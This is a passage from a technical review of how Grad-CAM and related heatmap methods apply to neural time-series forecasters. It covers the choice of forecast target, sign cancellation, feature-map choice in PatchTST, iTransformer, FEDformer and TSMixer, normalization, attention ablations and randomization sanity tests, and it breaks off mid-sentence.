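### What each choice explains

Consider a forecaster that predicts two days from two inputs:

ŷ₁ = 10 + a + 0.1b
ŷ₂ = 10 − a + 0.1b

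With a = 2 and b = 10, the forecasts are 13 and 9, and the loss is the mean of their squared errors. The table shows how the gradients depend on the number chosen.

| Number to differentiate | Question | Gradient for a | Gradient for b |
|---|---|---|---|
| ŷ₁ | What moves the forecast for day one? | 1 | 0.1 |
| ŷ₂ | What moves the forecast for day two? | −1 | 0.1 |
| Mean of ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ | What moves the overall level? | 0 | 0.1 |
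| ŷ₂ − ŷ₁ | What moves the change between the days? | −2 | 0 |
| Loss, if the true values are 12 and 8 | What moves the error? | 0 | 0.2 |
| Loss, if the true values are 12 and 10 | What moves the error? | 2 | 0 |

Input a is either the most important input or irrelevant, depending on the row, so a user should choose the forecast value that fits their question. Kreuzer, Zdravkovic and Papapetrou (2025) do this in *PAX-TS*, a method that changes the inputs slightly and records how the forecast changes. For "Why is the forecast of productivity at 15:00 so low?" they examine the value at 15:00, and for a question about the trend they examine the slope of the forecast. They also use the forecast's maximum. The gradient of the maximum is the gradient of whichever step is highest, so a Grad-CAM map of the maximum could change abruptly when a different step becomes the highest.

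*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) describes Finer-CAM, an image-recognition method that explains why one class scores higher than a similar one. Someone using a forecaster could likewise explain the difference between two forecast values, such as why the forecast is higher for Friday than for Monday.

Explaining one forecast value at a time requires a separate map for each future step. *GeoXplain* (2026) does this for the weather model Aurora, which forecasts six hours at a time and feeds each result back in. For each lead time, the tool computes one chosen number from the last prediction and takes its gradients with respect to the original weather data. Users can compare the maps to see how the influence of that data changes as the forecast extends further ahead.

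### Cancellation over the horizon

Averaging the forecast over the horizon gives one map instead of many, but effects with opposite signs cancel. In the table, *a* raises the first day by as much as it lowers the second, so the gradient of the mean with respect to *a* is zero, even though *a* accounts for the whole difference between 13 and 9.

The same happens in Grad-CAM. Before ReLU, its scores are linear in y, so the map for the mean forecast is exactly the average of the maps for the single steps. Suppose a network has two positions, and the maps before ReLU are (3, −1) for day one and (−3, 2) for day two. There are at least three ways to combine them:

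- Differentiating the mean gives (0, 0.5), or (0, 1) after normalizing.
- Applying ReLU to each day's map and then averaging gives (1.5, 1), or (1, 0.67) after normalizing.
- Averaging the absolute values gives (3, 1.5), or (1, 0.5) after normalizing.

The first position is the bluest cell in one map and the reddest in the other two.

Kraus, Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Right on Time*, chose the signed average for integrated gradients because they expected one explanation per future step to be too much for people to read. People mark misleading stretches of the look-back window, and training penalizes the square of the averaged scores there. A forecaster could in principle keep relying on a marked time step without penalty if that step's effects across the horizon add up to zero.

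Some evidence suggests that real forecasters have effects of both signs. Kreuzer and colleagues examined six models on ten datasets, with 20 steps of input and 20 of output, and sorted the 60 resulting input-by-output matrices by eye. Five had distinct regions of positive and negative influence, and their average error was 29% of the no-change forecast's. Eight were almost entirely of one sign, and their average error was 97% of the no-change forecast's. Five cases are few, and they may come from easier datasets. Still, because positive and negative effects cancel in a signed average, it risks hiding the most in the models that forecast best. When Kreuzer and colleagues summarize how strongly one variable affects another, they take absolute values before averaging.

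### Explaining the loss

Training already reduces the whole forecast to one number, the loss, so it is a convenient target. For a mean squared error over T future steps with true values yₕ, its gradient is

∂L/∂Aₖ(t) = (2/T) Σₕ (ŷₕ − yₕ) · ∂ŷₕ/∂Aₖ(t)

Each step's gradient is multiplied by that step's error, so the steps with the largest errors dominate the map and well-predicted steps almost vanish. The sign also reverses depending on whether the forecast was too high or too low. If the forecast is perfect, all gradients are zero and the map is blank, even though the forecaster still used its inputs. The last two rows of the table have the same inputs and forecasts, but a different input appears to matter in each because the actual future values differed.

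A loss map therefore explains the error, and nobody can compute it when the forecast is made because the true values are not yet known. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) uses Shapley values, the game-theory rule behind SHAP, to divide the reduction in squared error among all the values in the look-back window, and calls the result "a retrospective error attribution". A positive score means that knowing the value made the forecast more accurate, whether it raised or lowered the forecast.

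Zhao and colleagues also tested how much the choice matters, using three kinds of forecaster on three datasets. Scoring the forecast instead of the error moved the average position of importance in the 24-step window by at most 0.3 steps and changed the top variable in one of the nine cases. This suggests that the choice has little effect on broad profiles. However, they built these profiles by averaging absolute scores over many windows, which removes the signs. A single Grad-CAM heatmap is not averaged this way, so it may be less stable.

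### ReLU and the inputs that lower a forecast

Grad-CAM's ReLU step suits a class score because evidence for a dog distracts from why a network classified an image as a cat. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) calls the step a heuristic but defends applying it at the end of the calculation, arguing that an explanation should highlight positive contributions.

Time steps that lower a forecast matter as much as those that raise it, but ReLU sets their negative scores to zero. Suppose the scores before ReLU are (1, −6, 0, 0.5). The second time step's score has by far the largest magnitude, and it lowers the forecast. After ReLU and normalization, the map is (1, 0, 0, 0.5), so the second step looks as irrelevant as the third. Someone using this map to find out why the forecast is so low would miss the main reason.

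The heatmap for an exchange-rate forecast even depends on the direction of the quote. A forecast of ŷ renminbi per dollar is also a forecast of 1/ŷ dollars per renminbi. The gradients of 1/ŷ are those of ŷ multiplied by −1/ŷ², so every score changes sign. ReLU then keeps exactly the positions it removed before, although the network and its forecast are the same. Selvaraju and colleagues use this reversal deliberately for images, negating the gradients to find regions that count against a class.

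The simplest remedy is to omit ReLU and use two colors, one for each sign. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) study networks that predict how authentic people find an image, and note that explanations can show which regions raise the estimate and which lower it. The sign of a score can mislead, though, because each score is a gradient times a feature value, and in many networks feature values can be negative. If the gradient is 3 and the value is −2, the score is −6, yet increasing the feature would raise the forecast.

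Another option is to show only magnitudes. *Uncovering the Background-Induced bias in RGB based 6-DoF Object Pose Estimation* (Govi, Sapienza and colleagues, 2023) adapts Grad-CAM to a network that estimates an object's rotation from a photograph, where negative angles matter as much as positive ones. It replaces ReLU with the absolute value, and it replaces each feature's average gradient with the square root of the sum of its squared gradients so that opposite gradients don't cancel. For the earlier forecaster, with feature map (3, 1, 0, 2) and gradients (−2, 0, 0, 2), this formula gives a weight of 2.8 and a map of (8.5, 2.8, 0, 5.7). This is better than the empty map from standard Grad-CAM, but it still highlights the second step, which has no effect, and it doesn't show that the first and last steps push the forecast in opposite directions.

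Interpreting signs also requires knowing what the forecast is high or low compared with. In *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) point out that a classifier has a natural reference, the boundary between classes, whereas a predicted quantity has none until the user sets one. They also want scores in the unit of the prediction, such as dollars, and advise against applying classifier methods to regression unchanged. Grad-CAM can't account for a reference value, because subtracting a fixed number from the forecast leaves all gradients the same. A user who asks "Why 7.2 and not 7.0?" therefore gets the same heatmap as one who asks "Why 7.2 and not 6.0?"

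### Horizon Activation Mapping

*Horizon Activation Mapping for Neural Networks in Time Series Forecasting* (Hans and Kandappan, 2026) adapts Grad-CAM's idea and name to compare forecasters with very different architectures, but it measures the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the network's weights. For each future step h, a "causal" mask keeps the loss from steps 1 to h, and an "anti-causal" mask keeps the loss from step h + 1 to the end. The method computes the norm (overall size) of each masked loss's gradient and averages the norms over the dataset.

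This produces two curves over the horizon. One rises as the causal mask includes more steps, and the other generally falls as the anti-causal mask removes them. Hans and Kandappan compare each curve with a straight line, which they take to represent equal activity at every step. They also mark where the curves cross, because the steps before that point produce the same average norm as the steps after it.

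The comparison between model families covers seven forecasters trained on ETTm2, a set of readings from an electrical power transformer, at horizons of 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps. CycleNet, N-Linear and NHITS are MLP-based or linear, while FEDformer and Pyraformer use self-attention. SpaceTime is a state-space model, which carries a running summary forward in time, and Multi-Resolution DDPM generates forecasts by removing noise step by step. Pyraformer's gradients emphasized the early part of the horizon, and it had the largest errors. SpaceTime's causal curve was almost straight at 96 steps but rose steeply toward the end at longer horizons. In CycleNet, which stores a repeating cycle, the curves for the stored values had spikes at multiples of the cycle's length.

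Other experiments changed the models' training or design. Dropout, which randomly switches off hidden features during training, more than tripled the gradient norms in NHITS at 720 steps. N-Linear subtracts the window's last value before forecasting. This subtraction cut its errors by 16%, lowered the causal curve over the first 23% of the horizon, and raised it afterwards.

The straight line is a questionable standard. If every step's gradient had the same size but pointed in an unrelated direction, the norm of their sum would grow with the square root of the number of steps. Halfway through the horizon, the curve would reach 71% of its maximum, compared with 50% for the line, even though all steps contribute equally. The two curves would cross in the middle. Hans and Kandappan report roughly this pattern for the noise-based Multi-Resolution DDPM, so its curves may reflect unrelated gradient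 directions more than any emphasis on part of the horizon.

The curves describe how strongly different parts of the forecast horizon would affect the weights in training. Their horizontal axis is future time, and the method gives no score to any past step or input variable. It could help someone choose between forecasters, but it could not show whether TSMixer relied on imports or on the CSI 300.

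### Scoring each past step for each future step

*NVExplain* does score the past. Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026), in *NVExplain*, produce a matrix with a row for each lag (a past time step, counted relative to the present) and a column for each future step. They slide the look-back window along the series and record the vector by which the forecaster represents each window. The distance m between two consecutive vectors measures how much the representation changed when the window moved. The score of lag j for future step h is

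S(j, h) = Σₐ m(a) · exp(−a/sₕ), for a = 0, …, j − 1

where a is the age of the change and sₕ is a preset number that increases with h. A final formula turns each column into shares that add up to 1.

They tested it on MOMENT, a pretrained forecasting model, with 128 lags and 72 future steps. For each future step, they replaced the top-ranked lags with the dataset's average. A step passed if its forecast changed by at least a minimum amount and clearly more than it did when they replaced random or low-ranked lags. The table gives the percentage of steps that passed in these preliminary results. The full version of NVExplain adds a simple linear model fitted to the forecasts of slightly altered windows.

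| Method | ETTh1 (power transformer) | Exchange rates | Influenza | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVExplain, matrix only | 99.1 | 88.9 | 67.1 | 96.3 |
| NVExplain, full version | 96.8 | 59.9 | 50.6 | 72.1 |
| TimeSHAP | 99.1 | 67.6 | 44.4 | 64.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 83.8 | 83.8 | 76.1 | 48.5 |
| Attention weights | 21.8 | 13.3 | 15.6 | 54.2 |
| Random scores | 13.9 | 17.3 | 17.0 | 7.4 |

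The matrix is best or joint best on three of the four datasets, and it took about 2 seconds on ETTh1, compared with 52 seconds for integrated gradients. However, the formula gives reason for doubt because the future step h enters only through sₕ, which Li and colleagues set in advance. The differences between columns therefore come from these preset values, not from the model's separate forecasts.

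The rows have a similar problem. Every term in the sum is zero or positive, so S(j, h) never falls as j increases. As published, the formula so ranks the lags in the same order for every model, window and future step. Li and colleagues describe their weather map as concentrated on recent lags. If so, the test replaced the latest values each time, and the high pass rates show that MOMENT depends on recent data. A rule that always picks the latest lags would score equally well, but they did not include one among the baselines.

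The step-by-step matrices of Kreuzer and colleagues avoid this weakness because they record how each forecast value responds when an input changes. On monthly rainfall, they found that the recurrent network SegRNN relied mostly on the last month, while the more accurate transformer MultiPatchFormer showed a clear yearly pattern. Grad-CAM can also produce one map per future step, but each map needs its own backward pass. The shortest task in the exchange-rate study would need 16 maps instead of one.

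## Where the feature map comes from in transformer and MLP forecasters

Grad-CAM needs a forecast value to explain and a layer whose hidden features have positions. In a convolutional network, users usually choose the last convolutional layer, whose positions follow the order of the input. Transformers and MLPs have no such layer, so the user must use something else as the feature map. The map's positions may stand for time steps, variables, both or neither, depending on the forecaster.

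### Six candidates in every transformer block

Researchers have met the same problem with vision transformers, which cut a photograph into square patches and turn each patch into a token. A transformer is a stack of blocks. Each block first lets the tokens exchange information through attention and then passes every token separately through a small MLP. It adds the result of each step to the tokens instead of replacing them, an arrangement called a residual connection. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues list six places in a block that could supply the feature map:

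1. the normalized tokens, just before attention
2. the attention weights, which set how much each token takes from every other
3. the output of each attention head (a block has several sets of attention weights, called heads)
4. the tokens after attention, normalized again
5. the output of the small MLP
6. the tokens as they leave the block

The user must also choose whether to average the gradients over the patch tokens or take the gradients of the classification token. In a standard vision transformer, this extra token represents no part of the image, and the final layer computes the class score from it alone. With these two options, ViT-B/16, a standard model with 12 blocks, has 12 × 6 × 2 = 144 possible maps for one image and one class.

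Wall and colleagues published such maps for a photograph of a terrier that the model had classified correctly. Some maps highlighted the dog, some highlighted its surroundings, and some looked almost like a negative of the dog. Maps made from patch-token gradients at the last block could be nearly blank, because the patch tokens that block outputs never reach the final layer.

A reader can interpret such a map only if the paper states which one it is. Wall and colleagues checked 175 papers that had applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers. Only 26 justified their adaptation or explicitly relied on an earlier paper that did. Another 101 cited only the original Grad-CAM paper or variants for convolutional networks, 17 cited only a code library, and 13 cited nothing. The other 18 cited an adaptation without clearly saying whether they had used it. Of the 13 papers that described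 their own adaptation, five did not specify exactly where they took the feature map from. The sample covers only a few open-access outlets, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

The audit covers only image models, but transformer forecasters consist of the same blocks, so "Grad-CAM on a transformer" is just as ambiguous for a time series. However, the forecasters below have no classification token, so which tokens have gradients in the last block depends on how each model computes its forecast. Also, an image patch always covers a known region of the photograph, but *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) points out that a real-valued series has no canonical token. The table shows what a position represents in several forecasters before their layers mix the positions.

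| Forecaster | One position holds | Time axis | Variable axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | a patch of one variable | yes, in patches | yes, but each forecast uses one variable |
| iTransformer | the whole window of one variable | no | yes |
| FEDformer | all variables at one time step | yes | no |
| TSMixer (alternating design) | one variable at one time step | yes | yes |
| N-BEATS, N-HiTS | the whole window | no | no |
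| DLinear | (no hidden layer) | – | – |

*Interpretable AI for Time-Series* applies Grad-CAM only to its convolutional network, so it doesn't have to choose a feature map in its transformer. For the transformer it uses attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers into one map.

### PatchTST uses one variable at a time

*A Time Series is Worth 64 Words* (Nie, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) introduced PatchTST. By default, the model splits a look-back window of 336 time steps into 42 patches. Each patch is 16 steps long and starts 8 steps after the previous one, so neighboring patches overlap by half.

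This overlap makes the map hard to stretch correctly. If software copies each of the 42 scores over 8 time steps, each colored block covers only the first half of its patch. PatchTST also extends the window with eight copies of the latest value, so the last patch consists of the last eight steps and those eight copies. A red block at the end may therefore mostly reflect that one value.

PatchTST runs each variable through the network separately, using the same weights for all of them. Its forecast for an exchange rate thus depends only on that rate's own past. Imports and interest rates can influence the weights during training, but once training is over their effect on the exchange-rate forecast is exactly zero. Any score for them is an error, and nobody needs an experiment to find it. (The user does need to switch the network out of training mode. PatchTST contains batch normalization,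 which during training rescales features using statistics from the whole batch and so links the series in it.)

Such an error can easily happen because programs usually process all variables together, so the hidden layer contains tokens for every variable. If the software averages the gradients over all these tokens, it applies the resulting weights to the imports tokens too, and imports get a color in the heatmap.

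An accurate forecast also does not imply that the model used several variables. Nie and colleagues compared PatchTST, which processes each variable separately, with a version whose tokens combined the variables. On the Traffic dataset, which has 862 road sensors, the mean squared error at a 96-step horizon was 0.367 for PatchTST and 0.595 for the combined version.

PatchTST ends in one linear layer that takes all the patch tokens of a variable at once. Before rescaling, the forecast for one future step is

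ŷ = b + Σₚ Σₖ wₖ(p) zₖ(p)

where zₖ(p) is hidden feature k of patch p after the last block. HiResCAM is exact for networks of this form, so it gives the true contribution of each final token, whereas Grad-CAM does not. However, a final token is not the same thing as the patch it started from, since attention has mixed the tokens by then.

### iTransformer has a token for each variable

*iTransformer* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reverses this arrangement. The first layer converts each variable's whole window into one token, and attention then runs between variables. At the end, the model computes each variable's forecast from that variable's token alone, as the equations in *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) show.

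This token has no time axis. In the official code, the first layer turns 96 time steps into 512 hidden features, each a weighted sum of all 96 values, so no feature corresponds to a particular time step. A map of iTransformer's tokens can therefore rank variables but not time steps. Its attention weights have no time axis either. As would be expected, *Learning Temporal Saliency for Time Series Forecasting with Cross-Scale Attention* (Delibasoglu and Heintz, 2025) could not recover the important time steps of synthetic data from iTransformer's attention map.

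Even the ranking of variables fails at the encoder output, the layer just before the forecast. Suppose there are four variables and one hidden feature, with values (2, 5, 1, 3), and the model forecasts the first variable by multiplying its feature value by 4. The gradients are (4, 0, 0, 0), because this last step uses only the first variable's token. Grad-CAM multiplies the feature values by the average gradient, which is 1, so it returns (2, 5, 1, 3). The second variable gets the highest score, although its token cannot affect the forecast at this step.

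The scores of the other variables do have a meaning, though not the one a reader would expect. Suppose the final step is a single linear layer that all N variables share. The forecast for variable n is then ŷₙ = b + Σₖ wₖ hₖ(n), where hₖ(n) is hidden feature k of its token. Grad-CAM's weight for feature k is wₖ/N, so the score of any variable m is

G(m) = ReLU( (1/N) Σₖ wₖ hₖ(m) ) = ReLU( (ŷₘ − b)/N )

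This is variable m's own forecast for the same future step, apart from a constant and a scale factor. If the model predicts that imports will end far above their recent average, imports turn red in the map for every variable, including the exchange rate, because the formula does not depend on which forecast the user wants to explain. If the final step has several layers, the maps can differ between forecasts, but the other tokens still have zero gradients and averaging still colors them.

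In the example, HiResCAM returns (8, 0, 0, 0). This is exact for this layer but equally useless for ranking variables, because the first variable always gets the whole score. The other variables may have had a large influence earlier, when attention copied information from their tokens into the first token. To see that influence, the user has to take the feature map from before the first attention layer. Several nonlinear layers then follow the map, so neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM is guaranteed to be exact.

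### FEDformer combines the variables first

Older transformer forecasters combine all the variables at each time step into one token, as *EMAformer* (2025) describes. FEDformer, the runner-up in the exchange-rate study, is one of them. Its first layer merges the variables, so a Grad-CAM map of its tokens can rank time steps but not variables. In its abstract, *iTransformer* criticizes such tokens for fusing distinct physical measurements, which may also respond to the same event with different delays, and warns that the result may be "meaningless attention maps".

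FEDformer also mixes its time steps. It uses a Fourier transform to rewrite the series as a sum of waves, each of which extends over the whole window. According to *A Review of the Long Horizon Forecasting Problem in Time Series Analysis* (2025), it keeps a fixed number of these waves, multiplies them by learned weights, and turns the result back into a series. For example, keeping only the flattest wave, which is the average, turns the window (8, 0, 0, 0) into (2, 2, 2, 2), so the spike at the first step is spread equally across all four. The residual connection then adds the original values back, which gives (10, 2, 2, 2). FEDformer keeps more than one wave, but the spike still spreads to other positions.

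The usual advice to take the map from the last layer can also mislead. FEDformer has an encoder for the look-back window and a decoder for the forecast, and its last layer is in the decoder. The decoder's positions cover the second half of the window and then the whole horizon. With a window of 96 steps and a horizon of 96, it has 48 + 96 = 144 positions, two thirds of which are future steps. Stretching the last layer's map over the look-back window therefore gives past steps scores that belong mostly to future ones.

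### Two forecasters called TSMixer

Two different designs share the name TSMixer. Kong and colleagues describe one that cuts the series into patches, each with several hidden features. The design in *TSMixer* (2023) works on a table with a row for each time step and a column for each variable. A time-mixing layer combines the values in each column, and then a feature-mixing layer combines the values in each row. These layers alternate, and a final layer converts the window length to the horizon length. In the formulas in *Mixing It Up* (2025), the time-mixing layers map T time steps to T time steps, so the table keeps its shape.

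At first sight this alternating design is ideal for a heatmap of variables against time. But its table has only one number in each cell, and Grad-CAM needs several hidden features at each position to have anything to weight. There are three ways to proceed:

- Treat the variables as the hidden features. Grad-CAM then sums over them, which leaves one score per time step and no ranking of variables.
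- Treat every cell as a position. There is then a single hidden feature with a single weight α, and the score of variable v at time t is ReLU(α · A(t, v)).
- Give each variable its own average gradient as a weight, but skip the sum. This produces a separate row for each variable, but it is no longer standard Grad-CAM.

With the second option, normalization removes the size of α, so only its sign affects the map. The map shows the positive hidden values if α is positive and the negative ones if α is negative. Two forecasters with the same hidden values would get the same map as long as their average gradients had the same sign, even if they used those values differently.

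The patch-based design does not have this problem, since Grad-CAM can weight the several hidden features of each patch. Grad-CAM then produces one score for each patch of each variable. In a version that keeps the variables separate, as PatchTST does, any score for a variable other than the one being forecast is an error.

The heatmap rows in the exchange-rate study differ between variables. Such rows could come from the patch-based design, or from the alternating design under the second or third option. A red cell for imports would mean something different in each case, and under the second option it would not even be evidence that TSMixer used imports.

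### Dense layers and linear models

N-BEATS and N-HiTS are MLP forecasters made of dense layers, in which every unit receives every input. N-HiTS first shortens the input window by pooling neighboring values. After the first dense layer, no unit in either model corresponds to a particular time, such as Tuesday or last month. The units also have no natural order, so shuffling them along with their weights leaves the forecasts unchanged.

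If a user lines up a hidden layer's 512 units and stretches them over a 96-step window, the heatmap shows clear red and blue areas. Shuffling the units would move those areas without changing the model. Applied correctly, Grad-CAM treats the whole layer as one position with 512 features, so it gives the entire window one score and the heatmap is a single color.

These models have a time axis between their blocks. Each block subtracts the part of the window it has accounted for and passes on the remainder, which still has one value per time step. This is only one hidden feature, so Grad-CAM would only show the remainder itself, as it would show the hidden values of the alternating TSMixer.

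Linear forecasters have no hidden layer, so they have no feature map for Grad-CAM to use. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, left Grad-CAM out of their analysis of a linear model because it is not defined there. One could treat the input window as the feature map, but with only one feature, the heatmap would show the window's own values.

The weights make a better explanation anyway. DLinear, which Zeng, Chen and colleagues proposed in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, has separate weights for the trend and the remainder, but the two sets combine into one set of weights on the original values. Suppose the window has two steps, the trend is their average m, and the model computes

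ŷ = m + 0.5 · (x₂ − m)

Since m = (x₁ + x₂)/2, this equals 0.25x₁ + 0.75x₂. The second step has three times the weight of the first in every window.

### What a token holds after mixing

Even when a hidden layer has the right axes, its positions may no longer correspond to the inputs they started from. Convolution limits this problem because each position depends only on a fixed stretch of the window, but an attention or time-mixing layer can carry information from any position to any other in one step.

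If an input has two time steps, x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 5, and a mixing layer swaps them, then h(1) = 5 and h(2) = 3. For a forecast of 2 · h(1) = 10, HiResCAM at this layer returns (10, 0), which is the exact contribution of each hidden value. But h(1) equals x₂, so the heatmap highlights step one even though the forecast depends only on step two.

A residual connection reduces the error by keeping some of the original content in place. If h(1) = x₁ + x₂ = 8, the forecast is 16 and HiResCAM returns (16, 0). Step one now contributes 6 of the 16, but the other 10 still come from step two.

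In the alternating TSMixer, one time-mixing layer and one feature-mixing layer are enough to make every cell of the feature map depend on every number in the input. In iTransformer, attention mixes the variables, so each variable's token comes to depend on all of them. PatchTST's tokens can exchange information across the window but not across variables, so each position on its variable axis still depends on only one input variable.

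Choosing a layer therefore involves a trade-off. Tokens in an early layer still represent their own inputs, but many nonlinear steps separate them from the forecast. HiResCAM may be exact in the last layer, but the tokens there are mixtures of inputs. Wall and colleagues make the same observation about images and note that middle layers often give more plausible maps than the last one. A plausible map need not be faithful, however, so this is not a reason to prefer middle layers for a forecaster.

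### The part of the forecast that bypasses the feature map

Many forecasters remove the average from the window before the network sees it. PatchTST subtracts the window's mean μ, divides by its standard deviation σ, and reverses both steps at the end:

ŷ = μ + σ · f(z), where z = (x − μ)/σ

Suppose the mean is 100, the standard deviation is 4 and the network's output f(z) is 0.5. The forecast is 100 + 4 · 0.5 = 102. The feature maps lie inside f, so Grad-CAM's heatmap concerns only the 2, because the 100 is added outside the network. The imbalance can be larger for an exchange rate. With a mean of 7.10, a standard deviation of 0.02 and the same output, the forecast is 7.11, and the heatmap concerns only the 0.01.

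The user may want to know why the forecast is above the recent average, and the map at least refers to the right quantity for that question. But the map can't explain why the forecast is 102, because the window's level doesn't affect the map. Adding 10 to every value in the window leaves z, the feature maps and the heatmap unchanged, but raises the forecast from 102 to 112. Because raising every past value by a small amount raises the forecast by the same amount, the forecast's input gradients over the window must sum to exactly 1, whereas Grad-CAM's scores have no such property.

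iTransformer normalizes in the same way, variable by variable, and restores the scale at the end, as *Quantum Neural Network Architectures for Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2025) describes. It restores only the mean and standard deviation of the variable it forecasts. The levels of all the other variables are lost. An iTransformer that forecasts an exchange rate would make the same forecast whether the US interest rate had hovered around 1% or 5%, as long as its movements within the window had the same shape. A red cell for the interest rate could never mean that the rate was high.

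Normalization removes even more information from monthly series. A trade figure that stays constant throughout the window becomes a row of zeros, whatever its value. A monthly figure usually changes once or twice in a window of 32 trading days, so the token can represent the timing and relative size of these jumps, but not how much the country traded.

*Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) encountered the same gap when testing what iTransformer's tokens contain. After normalization, a token no longer holds its own series' mean or standard deviation. If the token later helps predict how volatile the series is, part of that information may have come through attention, from other variables or from extra tokens for the time and date. One variable's token can therefore contain indirect information about that variable's past that came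 from another variable.

Other designs have similar bypasses. N-Linear subtracts the window's last value from the input and adds it back to the output, so a heatmap of its network would cover only the predicted change from that value. FEDformer separates the trend from the rest and adds it back at the end, so a heatmap computed from the decoder's last feature map does not cover the trend.

### When attention makes little difference

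Several adaptations of Grad-CAM to vision transformers use the attention weights as the feature map. For a forecaster, such a map is informative only if the attention weights matter to the forecast. The evidence in *Why Attention Fails* (Liang, Zhu and Sun, 2025) suggests that they often matter little.

Liang and colleagues replaced the matrix of attention weights in several forecasters with one of three simpler matrices: the identity, so that each token attends only to itself; zeros, so that only the residual connection carries the tokens forward; or the mean, so that each token takes an equal share of every token. The table gives some of their results in mean squared error, except for Lag-Llama, which predicts probability distributions and has a different error measure.

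| Forecaster and data | Normal attention | Identity | Zeros | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST, ETTh1 (power transformer) | 0.404 | 0.381 | 0.384 | 0.392 |
| PatchTST, weather | 0.162 | 0.152 | 0.152 | 0.154 |
| Timer, ETTh1 | 0.368 | 0.382 | 0.393 | 0.365 |
| Timer, road traffic | 0.350 | 0.397 | 0.394 | 0.358 |
| Lag-Llama, exchange rates | 0.015 | 0.115 | 0.059 | 0.019 |

When Liang and colleagues replaced PatchTST's attention with the identity, its error on ETTh1 fell from 0.404 to 0.381. But the 0.404 baseline looks weak. Nie and colleagues had reported 0.370 or 0.375, depending on the window length, for the normal model on the same data and horizon, and Liang and colleagues list 0.383 for PatchTST on ETTh1 in a different experiment. Their appendix also prints identical figures for PatchTST and iTransformer at all four horizons, down to the error margins, so at least one set must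 be wrong. It is safer to conclude that PatchTST can forecast these datasets about as well with little or no attention than that removing attention improves it.

They also blended the attention weights of a trained PatchTST with noise and with a plain average. The error barely changed, but similar disturbances to the small MLPs raised it a lot. When they set the position codes, which mark the order of the patches, to zero, PatchTST's error stayed at 0.142, while the accuracy of a vision transformer fell from 89.8% to 32.4%. PatchTST can do without the codes because its final linear layer has separate weights for each patch. Liang and colleagues point out that the two models have almost the same architecture, but training led them to use it very differently. Evidence that attention maps work on vision transformers may therefore not transfer to forecasters.

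The result does not hold for all forecasters either. Timer and Lag-Llama, two pretrained forecasters, did clearly worse on some data when each token could attend only to itself, although Liang and colleagues consider their results consistent across models. On exchange rates, Lag-Llama's error rose more than sevenfold. This is probably because both models forecast from the latest token, so older tokens can affect the forecast only through attention, whereas PatchTST's final layer takes in all the tokens directly. Yet the plain average did nearly as well as normal attention in Timer, and it raised Lag-Llama's error much less than limiting each token to itself did. These models apparently need to mix their tokens, but the exact weights matter less.

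This casts doubt on heatmaps of attention weights. If a forecaster does about as well with equal weights, then the differences between its learned weights, which are all that a heatmap displays, have little to do with how well it forecasts. Multiplying the weights by gradients, as Grad-CAM-style versions do, should in principle help, since weights that do not affect the forecast have small gradients. But normalization then stretches even tiny scores to the full color range. However, Liang and colleagues measured only errors, and two models with the same average error can still make different forecasts. Attention may therefore shape an individual forecast without reducing the average error.

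The same finding means that maps of the tokens can be exact. With the identity in place of attention, PatchTST's tokens never mix, so each final token depends only on its own 16 values and the window's shared mean and standard deviation. The last layer is linear, so the normalized forecast is a constant plus one term for each patch, and HiResCAM computes these terms. On ETTh1, HiResCAM would thus give each patch's exact contribution for a forecaster with an error of 0.381, but Grad-CAM would still get the contributions wrong.

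## Testing heatmaps by randomizing the model or its training data

A randomization test destroys what the network has learned and checks whether the heatmap changes. If the heatmap stays the same, it cannot be showing anything the network learned. The test doesn't require the true explanation of a forecast, which nobody knows. Adebayo and colleagues introduced two such tests for image classifiers, one that randomizes the network's weights and one that randomizes its training labels.

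### How the two tests work

The weight test has four steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and compute the heatmap for the same image again.
3. Randomize the next layer down as well, recompute the heatmap, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Measure how similar each new heatmap is to the first one.

Adebayo and colleagues call this cascading randomization. In a second version, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others trained. They drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution (one without extreme values). A uniform distribution gave the same results. For ImageNet photographs, they used Inception v3, a convolutional network, and randomized it in 17 stages. They also tested a small convolutional network and an MLP on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (pictures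 of clothing).

For the label test, they shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labeled 7. They then trained a new network of the same design until it predicted the shuffled labels of more than 95% of the training images. A network can only do this by memorizing the images, and its accuracy on new images is no better than chance. They compared this network's heatmaps for test images with those of a network trained on the real labels. They ran this test on the digits and the clothing.

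They used four measures of similarity. Two are Spearman rank correlations, which compare the order of the pixels' scores, once with their signs and once as absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the maps in small patches, and the fourth compares the directions of their edges. Identical maps score 1 on all four. To see what unrelated maps score, they compared random noise with gradient maps for 50 images, and all four averages were within 0.002 of zero.

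### Grad-CAM passes on most measures

Adebayo and colleagues report that Grad-CAM and plain gradients pass both tests. Randomizing the weights changed Grad-CAM's heatmaps, and training the network on random labels made them more disconnected. Grad-CAM needs a convolutional layer, so its results come only from the convolutional networks.

Guided Grad-CAM fails the weight-randomization test. It multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a map from guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through each ReLU. With random weights, the heatmaps from both guided methods looked the same as before in every network and dataset tested. This fault can also occur when a network predicts a number instead of a class. In an Inception v4 model that estimated a child's age in months from an X-ray, the guided-backpropagation map with completely random weights was virtually indistinguishable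 from the trained model's map.

One measure contradicts Grad-CAM's pass. In the plot of structural similarity for Inception v3, Grad-CAM lies in a cluster at the top with guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the two methods that fail. By that measure its maps barely changed. Adebayo and colleagues don't explain this, but the formula for the index suggests a reason. For a patch with scores A in one map and B in the other, it is

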